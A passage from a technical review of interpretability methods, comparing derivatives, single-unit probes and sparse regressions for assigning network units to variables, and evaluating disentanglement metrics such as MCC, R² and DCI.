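E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x)φ(x) dx = −∫ f(x)φ′(x) dx = ∫ x f(x)φ(x) dx = E[x f(x)].

The boundary term vanishes if f grows slowly enough that f(x)φ(x) goes to zero at both ends. Since x has mean zero and variance 1, E[x f(x)] is the slope of the best straight-line fit. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, carry out the same step for several variables and any smooth density p:

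E[∂f/∂xⱼ] = −E[f(x) · ∂ log p(x)/∂xⱼ].

For a normal distribution with mean μ, the gradient of log p is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ). Substituting it gives Stein's identity.

The identity applies only to the signed mean of the derivatives, not to their mean absolute value or root mean square. It also does not give the coefficients of a regression that predicts the variables from the units.

It does lead to the single-unit R². If we standardise everything and write dₖ for the unit's mean derivative with respect to xₖ, the identity becomes

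correlation of the unit with xⱼ = Σₖ (correlation of xⱼ with xₖ) · dₖ.

In the two-unit network with a correlation of 0.8, u₁ has derivatives 1 and 0. Its correlation with x₂ is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.8, and squaring this gives the R² of 0.64. Standardising u₂ divides its derivatives by 1.90, so both become 0.527. Its correlation with x₂ is therefore 0.8 × 0.527 + 1 × 0.527 = 0.949, and squaring this gives the R² of 0.90.

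If the variables are independent, only one term of the sum remains and the R² is the square of the mean derivative, so the Jacobian and the probe must rank units in the same order.

### What makes all three agree

For the regression to agree as well, the units must also be uncorrelated with one another. Each unit's least-squares coefficient is then its correlation with the variable, because no unit can substitute for another or cancel another's noise. The Lasso likewise gives each unit the coefficient it would have if it were the only unit in the regression.

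So with independent normal variables and standardised, uncorrelated units, all three scores depend on the same number. If r is the correlation between a unit and a variable:

- the signed mean derivative is r
- the single-unit R² is r²
- the Lasso coefficient has the sign of r and the size |r| − λ, or is zero if |r| is at most λ

The scores must then rank the units in the same order, except where the Lasso ties units at zero. This result also holds for nonlinear units, but it fails in the two-unit network because u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.707 even when the input variables are independent.

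These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and trained networks rarely meet them. Haufe and colleagues point out that regression weights can be read directly as patterns only if the measured channels are uncorrelated, which they hardly ever are in real brain recordings. Units in the same layer of a network usually share inputs, so we should expect them to be correlated too.

### Inputs that are not normally distributed

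If a unit is a linear function of the variables, its mean derivatives equal its least-squares coefficients for any distribution. For a nonlinear unit, the two can be far apart. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give the example of f(x) = x³ when x is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The derivative, 3x², is 3 at both points, but the least-squares line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1.

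For other distributions with mean zero and variance 1, the mean derivative, 3E[x²], is always 3, but the slope, E[x⁴], depends on how heavy the tails are.

| Distribution of x | Mean derivative of x³ | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Uniform | 3 | 1.8 |
| Normal | 3 | 3 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 3 | 6 |

The regression gives more weight to extreme inputs, where x³ is steep. When the inputs are normally distributed, this extra weight makes the two equal.

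Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the gap. They split the gradient of log p into the part it would have for a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and a remainder r(x). The least-squares coefficients minus the mean derivatives then equal

E[(f(x) − E f(x)) · r(x)].

The gap is large when the unit's value covaries with the remainder, so neither curvature nor a non-normal distribution alone is enough to make it large.

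Stein's identity also fails if a unit's value jumps. Suppose a unit is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so software would compute a mean derivative of zero, but the least-squares slope for a standard normal x is 0.80. The identity still holds if the unit only has a kink, such as when it is zero up to a threshold and then rises steadily. But some SAEs use latents that jump from zero to a positive value at their threshold, and the average derivatives of these latents don't include the effect of crossing it.

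How much these failures matter in language models is disputed. Yan and colleagues used Stein's identity to interpret the Jacobian lens's averaged derivatives as an approximation to the best linear predictor of a model's final states from its states at an earlier layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects that the hidden states of transformers are far from normal, with heavy tails and a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do include a term for non-normality in their error analysis. In the language model Qwen3-8B, they found that the approximation improved as the starting layer got closer to the final one, because the errors from nonlinearity and from the distribution both shrank.

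### Choosing the distribution

A researcher can make Stein's identity hold by adding normally distributed noise to a single input and studying the network's response to the noisy copies. Two common methods of explaining a network's output do this. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over the copies. LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the network's outputs on them.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and an unpenalised linear version of LIME give the same result with enough samples. This holds even when the noise is correlated across variables, as long as both methods use the same noise. In their experiments, SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples than LIME. *GLIME* (2023) restates the equivalence and adds that the result approaches the ordinary derivative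 as the noise shrinks.

The amount of noise matters most for saturated units. The derivative of tanh(5x) at x = 1 is 0.0009. If we average it over noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it rises to about 0.26, because some noisy inputs fall on the steep part of the curve. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on how much an explanation can change between nearby inputs also gets tighter as the noise grows.

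The equality no longer holds when the regression includes a penalty. With a ridge penalty, the coefficients become (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)), where Σ is now the covariance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every variable, the penalty shrinks all coefficients by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the noise is correlated, the penalty can change the ranking.

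With these methods, derivatives and regression must agree around one input, but the noisy copies of that input may be unlike any real input. The methods also regress the network's response on its inputs, so they don't measure how well a unit predicts a variable.

### Suppressors and derivatives of the output

Derivatives of an output with respect to units behave more like regression coefficients than do the derivatives of units with respect to variables discussed so far. A linear decoder that reconstructs x₂ exactly from u₁ and u₂ must compute u₂ − u₁. Its derivative with respect to u₁ is −1, the same as the least-squares coefficient, even though the encoder's derivative of u₁ with respect to x₂ is zero.

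Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common explanation methods treat a suppressor. As in Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, their classifier receives one measurement with a signal and one with only correlated noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation k, the best classifier's weights have the ratio

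w₂/w₁ = −k s₁/s₂.

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the measurement with no signal gets a slightly larger weight in absolute value. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so it also assigns importance to the suppressor. Methods that remove a measurement or shuffle its values between examples, then record how much the classifier's error grows, do the same. When the weights are converted to a pattern, the suppressor again gets zero.

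Whether the gradient is wrong depends on what we want to know. Wilming and colleagues count a measurement as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and by that standard the gradient is wrong. But the classifier does use the suppressor and would make more errors without it.

Averaging does not always separate suppressors from informative measurements in nonlinear models. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The third measurement, x₃, contains no information about the label and serves only to remove a disturbance from the other two. The derivative of the product with respect to x₃ is

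(x₁ − x₃) − (x₂ + x₃),

which is non-zero for almost every input, so gradients credit the suppressor. The two brackets are independent signals with mean zero, so the signed mean of this derivative is zero. But so are the signed means for x₁ and x₂, whose derivatives are x₂ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃. Averaging with signs removes the suppressor only by removing everything else as well.

### Predicted scores in six situations

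The table below gives the scores for standardised units and variables. The derivatives are signed means of each unit's derivative with respect to the input, and the Lasso predicts the variable from all the units. In the rows for saturation and symmetric response, x is normally distributed and no other unit is related to x. In the last row, a rotation spreads each of 100 independent variables evenly over 100 units.

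| Situation | Unit and variable | Mean derivative | Single-unit R² | Lasso coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated variables | A copy of x₁, scored for x₂ (correlation 0.8), when another unit copies x₂ | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Redundant units | A slightly noisy copy of x, when another unit copies x exactly | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0 |
| Suppressor | u₁, scored for x₂, with independent variables | 0 | 0 | Negative for λ below 0.293, otherwise 0 |
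| Saturation | tanh(5x), scored for x | 0.86, but about 0.001 at x = 1 | 0.73 | 0.86 − λ |
| Symmetric response | x², scored for x | 0, but 1.13 if we average absolute values | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed code | Any of the 100 units, scored for any variable | 0.1 or −0.1 | 0.01 | Size 0.1 − λ for λ below 0.1, otherwise 0 |

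## How far do the rankings agree in trained networks?

Trained networks can contain correlated, redundant and saturated units together, so we can't predict from the theory how often the three scores will pick the same units and have to compare them directly. No published study appears to have ranked the same units with a single-unit probe, a Jacobian and a sparse regression and compared the lists. The PolarBERT team used all three kinds of score, but they computed derivatives for the summary's 256 numbers and ran the regression on SAE latents.

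Other studies compare two kinds of score, or several versions of one. When the scores are closely related, their top units are often mostly the same. Otherwise, they tend to share only a minority, though still more than expected by chance.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare only the top of each ranking, because the order of units barely related to the variable is mostly noise. Two random lists of s units from a layer of d units share s²/d units on average. For lists of 100 units from a layer of 768, the average is 13.0 units shared by two lists and 1.7 shared by all three if a third is added.

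Some studies report the fraction of units on one list that also appear on the other. Others report the Jaccard index, the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two equally long lists share a fraction f of their units, the Jaccard index is f/(2 − f). Two lists of 100 that share 50 units therefore have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or 0.33.

### Early rankings of neurons in BERT

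Early studies often tested a ranking with the same probe that had produced it. In the BERT experiment by Durrani and colleagues, for example, the probe's accuracy at labelling parts of speech was 90% when the team kept only the top fifth of the neurons, 28% with a random fifth and 17% with the bottom fifth. But zeroing a probe's smallest weights usually reduces its accuracy the least, so this test can't show whether another method would have chosen the same neurons.

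Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings of the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT. The variables were grammatical attributes of words, such as gender, number and tense, and the team tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. The rankings were:

- linear: the average size of a unit's weights in a linear probe trained on the whole layer
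- Gaussian: the order in which a probe that assumes normally distributed units adds them, each time taking the unit that helps most
- difference of means: how much a unit's average value differs between, say, singular and plural words

For an attribute with two values, the difference of means is proportional to the unit's covariance with the attribute. If the units were standardised, it would rank them in the same order as the single-unit R². The study therefore comes close to comparing regression weights with single-unit scores, but it includes no derivatives.

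In all 156 combinations, the three top-100 lists shared more than the 1.7 units expected by chance. The linear and difference-of-means rankings usually overlapped more than any other pair. The difference of means also gave similar lists for different languages, while the Gaussian lists rarely matched across languages. In one layer, the difference-of-means lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 units.

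### Separating the ranking from the probe

Antverg and Belinkov then tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They also tested each ranking in reverse, with the worst units first, and a random order. In almost half of the combinations, every original ranking did better than the random order, which did better than every reversed ranking, with both probes.

In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed units than the linear probe was with its best units. This happened in most of the part-of-speech tests, where a probe can do well by memorising common words such as pronouns, and the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one. In other combinations, the linear probe was more accurate with random or reversed units than the Gaussian probe was with its best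 units, because few informative units were normally distributed and the Gaussian probe modelled them badly.

A fair comparison of rankings therefore has to use the same probe for all of them. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets of units, but worse on larger sets.

### Changing the units

The team also changed the selected units and recorded which word the model predicted. They counted a change as targeted if the model kept the word but changed its attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made". They first tried ablation, and in layer 2 they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 units without affecting the output. Zeroing 600 to 700 caused many errors, but these were mostly predictions of meaningless punctuation.

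Shifting the units produced targeted changes much more often than zeroing them. The team moved each selected unit towards its average for the new value, for example from its masculine average towards its feminine one. They multiplied the difference between the two averages by up to eight, with larger multiples for units higher in the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units by difference of means produced targeted changes in 37% of predictions and errors of any kind in 49%. Zeroing the same units produced errors in 1% of predictions and no targeted changes.

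The difference-of-means ranking gave the most targeted changes in 19 of the 24 combinations tested this way, usually with the fewest units. In a second model, XLM-R, it led in 11 combinations, the linear ranking led in 8, and the two tied in 5.

But the test favours the difference of means. The test shifts each unit in proportion to the difference between the unit's averages, so the units this ranking puts first also tend to get the largest shifts. A fairer test would move every unit by the same number of standard deviations. The comparison between the linear and Gaussian rankings doesn't have this problem, and there the linear ranking usually produced more targeted changes, although it had often done worse on small sets when judged by probe accuracy.

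### Grading by vote

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) also argues that probe accuracy is a poor way to grade rankings, and proposes grading them by how well they agree with one another. It compares six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three rank units by their weights in a linear probe, trained with a Lasso, ridge or elastic net penalty respectively. The other three are the Gaussian method, the difference of means, and a threshold method. The threshold method scores a unit by the Jaccard index between the words on which it is highly active and the words that have the property.

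The team gave each method two scores. The average overlap is the mean Jaccard index between the method's top units and those of each other method. For the vote score, the top units in every other method's ranking get points, with more points for higher places. The units with the most points form a consensus list, and the vote score is the Jaccard index between this list and the method's own top units. Both scores are averages over the top 10, 30 and 50 units in three layers.

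The table shows the results for parts of speech in BERT. The accuracy columns come from a separate test, in which an unpenalised linear probe predicted from the selected units alone whether a word had a given part of speech. Half of the words did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| Method | Accuracy, 30 units | Accuracy, 100 units | Average overlap | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
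| Difference of means | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | not tested | not tested | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Threshold | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | not tested | not tested | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random units | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

A random selection of 100 units reaches an accuracy of 0.92, only 0.03 to 0.06 below the units the methods select, so accuracy at that size is weak evidence that a method found the right units. Ridge also ranks differently under the two ways of grading, with the highest accuracy but a much lower vote score than the Lasso.

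Fan and colleagues report that methods share over 60% of their top units, but this figure describes only the pairs that agree most. Elastic net shared up to 66% of its units with the difference of means and 64% with the Lasso, while the Lasso and the difference of means shared 55%. The average overlaps are lower partly because they are Jaccard indices, and a shared fraction of 66% is a Jaccard index of 0.49. They also include pairs that agree much less, since ridge shared at most 29% of its units with any other method. The highest average overlap for any method, 0.269, corresponds to a shared fraction of roughly 42%, which is a better summary of how far a typical pair agrees.

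Agreement also depended on the layer. Between BERT's middle and last layers, elastic net's vote score fell from 0.54 to 0.39, while the score for the difference of means barely changed. In the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, ridge had higher vote scores than the Lasso. Fan and colleagues suggest that units in those layers are highly correlated. This fits the gap between ridge and the Lasso, because the two methods treat redundant units differently.

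### Does a consensus mean that the units are right?

The voting scores rest on the assumption that units found by several methods are more informative. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could distort the vote. If three of the six methods always gave identical lists, each would have an average overlap of at least 2/5 = 0.40 with the other five, even if the lists were wrong. That is higher than any average overlap in the table. Lasso, ridge and elastic net differ only in the penalty they add to the same linear probe.

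Methods that work differently can also make the same mistake if they use the same data. In the earlier example with two variables correlated at 0.9, one unit copies x₁ and another carries x₂ with noise. Once the units are standardised, the single-unit R², least squares, ridge, the Lasso and elastic net all rank the copy of x₁ first for x₂, unless the penalty is so strong that both coefficients are zero. The copy's derivative with respect to x₂ is zero, but a vote that included the derivatives alongside these methods would still rank the copy first. Comparing the agreement with a random baseline would not reveal the mistake, because the agreement comes from a real correlation in the data.

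In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small neural network as a probe to predict whether a film review was positive from 116 latents of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. They scored each latent's contribution to the probe's output with input × gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over the different orders in which inputs could be added. When they ranked the latents by the size of these scores, the three rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with a ranking by the size of the probe's first-layer weights were at most 0.04.

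To check the scores, the team raised each latent while GPT-2 ran and recorded how the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" changed. The three scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of this change. Their correlations with its direction were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The three scores are algebraically identical for a linear probe, so their perfect agreement is uninformative. They had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the change and −0.05 with its direction. The probe's coefficients, which came from a logistic regression with the Lasso's penalty, correlated more with direction (0.41) than with size (0.10). These are weak results from one model and one task, and none of the correlations remained significant after statistical correction when the test was repeated on random sets of 20 latents. The gradients also describe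 the probe rather than GPT-2, so all three methods may correctly identify the latents the probe uses and still reveal little about which ones GPT-2 uses.

### Comparing the Lasso with single-unit scores

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) compared a Lasso selection with a ranking by single-unit AUC. They used the activations of all 12 BERT layers together, 9,216 units in total, to predict whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. The Jaccard index between the two selections was only 0.05 to 0.19, which means that lists of equal length would share about 10% to 32% of their units.

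The Lasso was much more consistent with itself. Its selections from different training sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.67 to 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets of the same size. But any two training sets shared at least three quarters of their texts, and the team had chosen the penalty partly to make the selections stable.

Redundancy probably explains much of the disagreement. When Blicharz and Grunwald set the selected units to their averages, a probe on all 9,216 units stayed nearly as accurate, so other units carried much of the same information. A ranking by AUC includes every good copy of a signal, although a few copies are enough for the Lasso to fit well. The overlap may be lower than the 55% Fan and colleagues found between the Lasso and the difference of means because they compared units within one layer. Combining 12 layers adds more near-copies, since a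 transformer passes much of each layer's activity to the next.

Even the same kind of regression can give very different lists of top features when the penalty changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used logistic regressions on the activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether it would answer "True" or "False". The top 30 features without a penalty shared about 23 with the top 30 at a weak penalty, 18 at a medium one and 4 at the strongest. Accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 100% at every penalty strength, so it doesn't indicate which list to use.

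### Probes, gradients and a sparse mask

The same study comes closest to comparing all three kinds of score. The team gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE in three ways. The probe score was a latent's effect on an existing truth probe, per unit of the latent's activity. The gradient score was the mean absolute derivative of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the latent. For the third ranking, the team gave each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights to reproduce the probe's output, with a penalty on their sum.

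The top 100 latents by probe score and the top 100 by gradient had 12 in common. This overlap is small but above the 0.6 expected by chance. The correlation between the two full rankings was 0.10. Of the top 16 latents in the sparse mask, 3 were also in the top 16 by probe score.

Neither result is a clean comparison of a probe, a Jacobian and a Lasso. The probe score is itself a derivative, of the probe's output with respect to the latent, so the first result mainly compares what the probe reads with what the model's answer depends on. The sparse mask predicts the probe's output instead of the variable, and its weights can only reduce contributions that the probe already makes. It also takes into account how active each latent is, which the probe score ignores. (Guo and colleagues also compared probe coefficients with gradients for SAE latents.)

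*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that score a network's inputs, argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they measure the same quantity and use the same baseline and the same kind of change to the input. By that standard, low overlap between the rankings from a probe and an output gradient doesn't show that either is wrong.

Rankings based on nearly the same quantity can be almost identical. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared two versions of activation × gradient in Pythia language models, one using a neuron's activation and the other a difference between activations. The top 50 neurons were the same, in the same order, and the top 1,024 had 944 in common. A larger change, which let the gradient also pass through later MLP blocks, left 42 of the top 50 in common but only 356 of the top 1,024, so comparing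 only the top 50 would have missed most of the difference.

### Grading scores by the groups they find

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (November 2026) judged scores by how useful they were for finding groups of neurons that a language model relies on. For each of about a million prompts, they picked the five highest-scoring MLP neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They linked neurons that were picked together unusually often and divided the resulting network into "communities" of 2 to 128 neurons. One community, for example, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel.

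Coverage is the share of separate test prompts for which at least one community passes three tests in the same set of layers, which can be a single layer. The tests measure how much an ablation at the last word changes the model's probabilities for the next word, using a measure called KL divergence:

- zeroing the community must change the probabilities substantially (at least 0.7)
- zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers must change them little (at most 0.2)
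- zeroing the community and the other neurons together must change them substantially (at least 0.7)

A few neurons that are important for many prompts remain active in the second and third tests. A prompt is covered if a small group of neurons accounts for what the MLP neurons in certain layers contribute to the prediction, so the rest of the prediction may be unexplained.

The team repeated the procedure with eight scores:

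| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next word's log probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
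| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

For the last row, Shilov and colleagues took the communities from the best score and swapped neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled groups still consist of neurons selected with a gradient-based score, so they are a hard baseline to beat. It is still striking that groups found from activations alone did no better than the shuffled ones.

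The tests measure effects on the output, which activation × gradient estimates, so the gradient-based scores had an advantage. The experiment also has no labelled variable. It shows that gradients help find neurons the model's predictions depend on, but doesn't test whether they identify the unit that represents a variable such as temperature or grammatical gender.

The best score, activation × gradient, agreed well with a very different method in one case. Another team had used interventions to identify neurons in layer 18 that help the same model with arithmetic. The top 40 neurons in that layer by activation × gradient included 17 of the 28 neurons identified for addition and 14 of the 15 identified for calculations with weekdays. A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would include almost none of them.

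## How are assignments graded when the right answer is known?

Methods that agree can still share a mistake, so researchers also test assignments on synthetic data, where they can compare the network's units with the generative factors that produced the inputs. (Without known factors, one can only compare methods or trained models with one another, as in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019).)

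The comparison produces a matrix of scores, which a metric reduces to one grade. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R², and two on DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). These metrics measure different kinds of recovery, so a network can score perfectly on one and poorly on another.

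### What counts as recovering the factors?

In the circuit example, the factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. A network with four units could recover them in three ways:

- scaled copies, where each unit is a multiple of one factor
- curved copies, where each unit is an invertible function of one factor, such as the cube of the resistance
- linear mixtures, where each unit is a different weighted sum of all four factors, and one can solve the sums for the factors

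With either kind of copy, every factor has its own unit. With mixtures, no factor does, although the units together lose no information.

To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the researcher correlates every unit with every factor, takes absolute values, finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total, and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. If each unit is a scaled copy of a different factor, the MCC is 1. If the units are instead curved functions of their factors that always rise or always fall, the MCC is below 1 with Pearson correlation but still 1 with Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the values.

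To compute R², the researcher fits a linear probe to predict each factor from all the units, then averages the probes' scores on new data. Units that are scaled copies of the factors score 1, and so do units that are linear mixtures of them. A high R² therefore means that the factors can be predicted linearly from the units together, but not that any factor has its own unit.

### How DCI works

DCI starts from a probe that predicts each factor from all the units. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of unit i in the prediction of factor j, for example the absolute size of its Lasso coefficient. For m units and d factors, the calculation has four steps:

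1. Divide each row by its sum, Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ, to get the share of unit i's importance that belongs to each factor.
2. Compute the entropy of the row, Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_d Pᵢⱼ. It is 0 if the unit matters for only one factor and 1 if it matters equally for all d.
3. Give the unit the score Dᵢ = 1 − Hᵢ.
4. Average these scores, weighting each unit by its share of the total importance in the matrix. The result is the disentanglement score, D.

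Completeness, C, applies the same idea to the columns, with logarithms to base m. It is high if each factor depends on a single unit. Informativeness, I, measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors.

For independent factors, the metrics grade the three kinds of recovery as follows:

| Recovery | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | R² (linear probe) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
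| Curved copies | Below 1 | 1 | Below 1 | 1 |
| Linear mixtures | Below 1 | Below 1 | 1 | Below 1, and 0 if every unit matters equally for every factor |

A perfect disentanglement score (D) isn't enough to show that the units recover the factors. Eastwood and colleagues proved that each standardised unit equals one factor, possibly with its sign flipped, if D, completeness (C) and informativeness (I) are all 1, the probe is linear, and there are as many units as factors. If the probe is nonlinear, the same scores show that each unit matches one factor up to a nonlinear transformation, provided that a unit's importance is zero only when the probe doesn't depend on it.

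An entropy-based score is also lower when the rest of a unit's importance is spread over many factors than when it all belongs to one. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes a network with 11 factors and 11 units in which each unit mainly reflects one factor, but D is only 0.6. A unit gets that score if 80% of its importance belongs to one factor and 2% to each of the other ten. If the remaining 20% all belonged to one other factor, the score would be 0.79, although the unit would arguably be harder to assign.

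### Equal grades for opposite assignments

Two contradictory assignments can also get exactly the same grade. Take the earlier network with u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = x₁ + x₂, and use the absolute values of its Jacobian entries and regression coefficients, derived earlier, as importances:

| | Jacobian, x₁ | Jacobian, x₂ | Regression, x₁ | Regression, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

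In the Jacobian, u₁ belongs to one factor and gets a score of 1, while u₂ is split evenly and gets 0. The total importance is 3, of which u₁ has 1, so D = (1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × 0 = 1/3. In the regression, u₁ is split evenly and gets 0, while u₂ gets 1. Since u₁ has two thirds of the importance, D is again 1/3.

Both grades correctly reflect mixing, but each comes from a low score for a different unit. The network computes u₁ from x₁ alone, and the regression gives u₁ a low score only because u₁ helps to cancel x₁ when predicting x₂. Eastwood and colleagues first divide each column by its sum, which changes both grades to 0.31 but doesn't resolve the disagreement. A researcher who publishes D should therefore publish the matrix too. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, similarly recommend reporting results for each factor separately, because an average can't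 distinguish a network that fails on one factor from one that is mediocre on all of them.

The choice of metric can also change which network looks best. Carbonneau and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets and ranked them by many metrics, including DCI. Some pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, and others were inversely related. When metrics disagree about a trained network, we can't tell which is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the network's units relate to the factors.

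### Correlated factors

Joshi and colleagues tested the metrics without training a network. They drew factors at random and calculated the "units" directly from them, as copies, mixtures, duplicates or noise. They therefore knew the correct grade for each set of units, so any error came from the metric. Most experiments used five factors and 1,000 examples. The team didn't study how often the same errors occur with trained networks.

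MCC went wrong when the factors were correlated. Suppose that two factors z₁ and z₂ have variance one and correlation ρ, and two units mix them:

u₁ = z₁ + εz₂ and u₂ = εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1.

The correlation of each unit with its matched factor is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

For ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent, 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8, and 0.99 if it is 0.95. The units are computed from the factors in the same way in each case, but MCC approaches 1 as the factors become more alike, because any mixture of them then resembles both. It also approaches 1 as ρ approaches −1. In the team's simulations, mixtures reached an MCC of 0.97. In the circuit, a thermostat that made temperature and current vary together would be enough to raise the MCC.

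R² stayed the same, because a linear probe can undo the mixing whatever the correlation. With ten factors, D was close to zero for all but the mildest mixtures. Joshi and colleagues count this as an error because mixtures preserve all the information. But a low grade is appropriate when the goal is to assign units to variables, since no factor has its own unit. Useless units get a similar grade, so D needs to be reported with a measure of prediction.

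### Missing and redundant factors

In another test, the team started with ten factors and kept perfect copies of only some of them. MCC was 1.0 even when nine of the ten were missing, because it averages only over matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors missing.

When factors are missing, D depends on whether each factor's column of importances has to sum to one. Joshi and colleagues prove that, without this requirement, D approaches 1 as the data grow, however many independent factors are missing. No unit helps to predict a missing factor, so its column contains almost no importance and has little effect on D. (Their account of the simulation is inconsistent, with D perfect in one place and steadily declining in another.) But if every column has to sum to one, as Eastwood and colleagues require, the noise in a missing factor's column gets as much weight as the importances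 in any other column. If nine units each perfectly copy a different one of ten factors, and the tenth factor's importance is spread evenly over them, D is 0.86.

Hidden units can leave out a factor without losing information. In the circuit, temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance. Two units that copy temperature and current therefore contain all the information about the four factors, so a fair metric would give them the maximum score.

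Joshi and colleagues tested two kinds of redundancy. When the missing factor was the cube of one other factor, R² and D stayed near 1, as they should. When it depended jointly on two other factors, as voltage depends on current and resistance, both metrics scored as if the missing factor were independent of the rest. MCC stayed at 1, but only because missing factors never affect it. They conclude that no existing metric detects redundancy that involves several factors. For R², this may be a limitation of the probes they used, since a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn to multiply current by resistance.

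Redundant factors can also lower a network's grade even when it has a perfect copy of each one. If one factor is the cube of another, a nonlinear probe can predict either factor from either unit. It may divide the importance between the two units, which lowers D. A linear probe avoids this, because only a factor's own copy predicts it exactly. But in the circuit, the units for temperature and resistance are duplicates after standardising, so even a linear probe can predict either factor equally well from either unit.

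### More units than factors

Hidden layers usually have far more units than factors to look for. With twice as many units as factors, linear mixtures still scored lower than cleaner codes on MCC and D. Later tests used up to ten units per factor.

For linear mixtures, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though the units were just as mixed. Comparing D across networks of different widths can therefore favour the wider network even when its units are no less mixed. D probably rises because a sparse probe needs only a few units to predict each factor and can use different units for different factors, which makes the units look specialised.

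MCC made the opposite error on distributed codes, scoring them too low. In one code, each factor had two units of its own, which encoded its sine and cosine. The two units together determine the factor, but MCC can match it to only one of them. The score was about 0.85 with two units per factor and fell to about 0.65 with ten, where each unit covered only a small part of the factor's range. D stayed near 1 because every unit belonged to a single factor.

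A third kind of code combined a curved copy of each factor with extra units that depended nonlinearly on several factors. R² collapsed as the number of extra units grew, even though the copies were still there. All the metrics were stable only for plain duplicates, where each unit is a scaled copy of one factor and several units may copy the same one.

### Grades for pure noise

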